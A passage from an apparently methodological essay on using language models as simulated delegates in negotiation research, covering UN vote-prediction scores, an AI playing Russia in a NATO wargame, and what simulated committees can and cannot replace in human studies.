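The scores for "yes" votes and abstentions work the same way, and 1 is perfect. Always voting yes would score about 0.30 for France. GPT-5 did much better, scoring between 0.57 for France and 0.79 for Russia, but still made many mistakes. The language of the prompt could change the score a lot. One version of Kimi K2, a Chinese model, scored 0.69 on American "no" votes when the prompt was in French and 0.00 when it was in Russian.

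Stronger models generally predicted votes better, and reasoning often helped, but it did not increase agreement in Andric's negotiations. One likely explanation for the difference is that predicting a vote is a problem with a right answer, which suits a model that is good at solving problems. The model reads one text and responds once, without anyone arguing back. In a negotiation, a delegate hears the same demand repeatedly, often with a small concession, and has to judge each time whether the new offer is good enough.

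Nangia and colleagues acknowledge that their test leaves out the negotiations before a vote. They also can't rule out that models remember historical votes from their training data. So even a perfect score would not show that a simulated delegate can resist pressure.

A better test could start with a draft that the United States vetoed. The model playing the United States would vote on it, then spend ten rounds with other players who offered amendments that didn't address the American objection. If it voted no at the start and yes at the end, it would have identified the position correctly but failed to hold it. The test should also include some amendments that do meet the objection, because a model that rejects every amendment isn't following its brief either.

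Models that play smaller parties may need extra checks. *Digital Pantheon* (2026) describes an earlier benchmark, based on 2,225 European Parliament records, in which models without special steering systematically favoured the positions of dominant parties.

### An AI Russia with human opponents

A simulation can also keep people in most of the roles and use AI only for a party that is hard to recruit. *Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026) describes a George Mason University exercise from November 2025 in which 15 military representatives from 12 NATO countries faced an AI that played Russia. The report calls the model "ChatGPT 4.0". In the scenario, Russia anchors a drilling platform in Norwegian waters near Svalbard.

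The AI acted coherently over several turns. When Norway tried to inspect the platform, the AI sent armed coast guard ships, protested at the UN, banned exports of Arctic crude oil and released staged footage of the boarding. These moves split the human players into those who wanted to keep pressing and those who wanted restraint.

Experts on Russia found the AI's behaviour recognisable but too rational. It never made a direct nuclear threat or reacted out of proportion, partly because the prompt penalised escalation and included little about how Vladimir Putin personally makes decisions. The AI also made factual mistakes, such as offering Poland better terms for liquefied natural gas, which Russia doesn't export to Poland.

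The exercise was a single game, and no human team played Russia for comparison. It shows that an AI opponent can give experienced officers difficult choices, but not that Russia would make the same moves. In a study of AI assistants, an overly rational opponent could make the assistant's advice look better than it is, because advice often depends on the other side acting sensibly.

*AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* suggests that an AI player can also affect the people playing with it. Researchers who use one should therefore include it in every condition, with the same instructions, and run it on a different model from the assistant's.

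### What simulated committees are good for

Simulated players are useful for piloting a scenario because they can reveal a brief that lacks a minimum, an option that nobody can use or a phrase that distracts from the main issue, as "without further information" did. Yao found that single answers, interviews and group discussions brought out largely different opinions, so it makes sense to try more than one format. But a simulated pilot can't show whether a topic is too easy or too hard. A notebook changed the agreement rates of two of Andric's models from almost zero to more than 90%, so researchers still need a few human committees to find the normal rate.

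Language models are even more useful for checking the study's measures, because the players don't have to be realistic for this purpose. A researcher can instruct Corland's player to move from 1 to 5 on the grants scale and cross one red line, then see whether the coders and software detect both. Simulated runs can also reveal technical faults. In one batch of Andric's negotiations, every request to GPT-5.2 returned an error, and the program recorded each error as opposition. The results looked exactly like a real deadlock until Andric checked where each action had come from.

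Simulations can also help researchers plan the sample size, provided that the main assumptions come from human data. Researchers can build an effect of known size into simulated results, add dropouts and count how often their analysis detects the effect. But they shouldn't use simulated committees to estimate how much human outcomes vary. If adopted funds had a standard deviation of $10 billion among human committees but only $5 billion among simulated ones, researchers relying on the simulation would plan for 16 committees per condition. They would need 63 to have an 80% chance of detecting a $5 billion shift, and with 16 the chance would be about 29%.

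If researchers have a dozen possible assistants and can test only three with people, a simulation may help them choose. Zhu and colleagues recommend this kind of screening. But a simulation that shows no effect shouldn't rule an assistant out, since Zhu and colleagues' agents didn't reproduce the effect of deaths on groups of equals.

Simulated committees can't yet replace human ones for measuring convergence, lost positions or role fidelity, because the simulated players' behaviour could produce or hide all three. They also can't reliably make up for a small or unrepresentative human sample. When Zhu and colleagues added simulated answers to unrepresentative samples of the individual participants, the estimate improved in only 41% of trials, and the average error rose.

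A researcher who wants to rely on simulated committees for more than this should first run the same scenario with people and no assistant. The human and simulated committees should match in how often they agree, how far apart their members finish and how often players break their briefs. A match would apply only to that scenario and that version of the model, and it wouldn't show that simulated players respond to an assistant as people do. At least one condition with an assistant would therefore need human players too.
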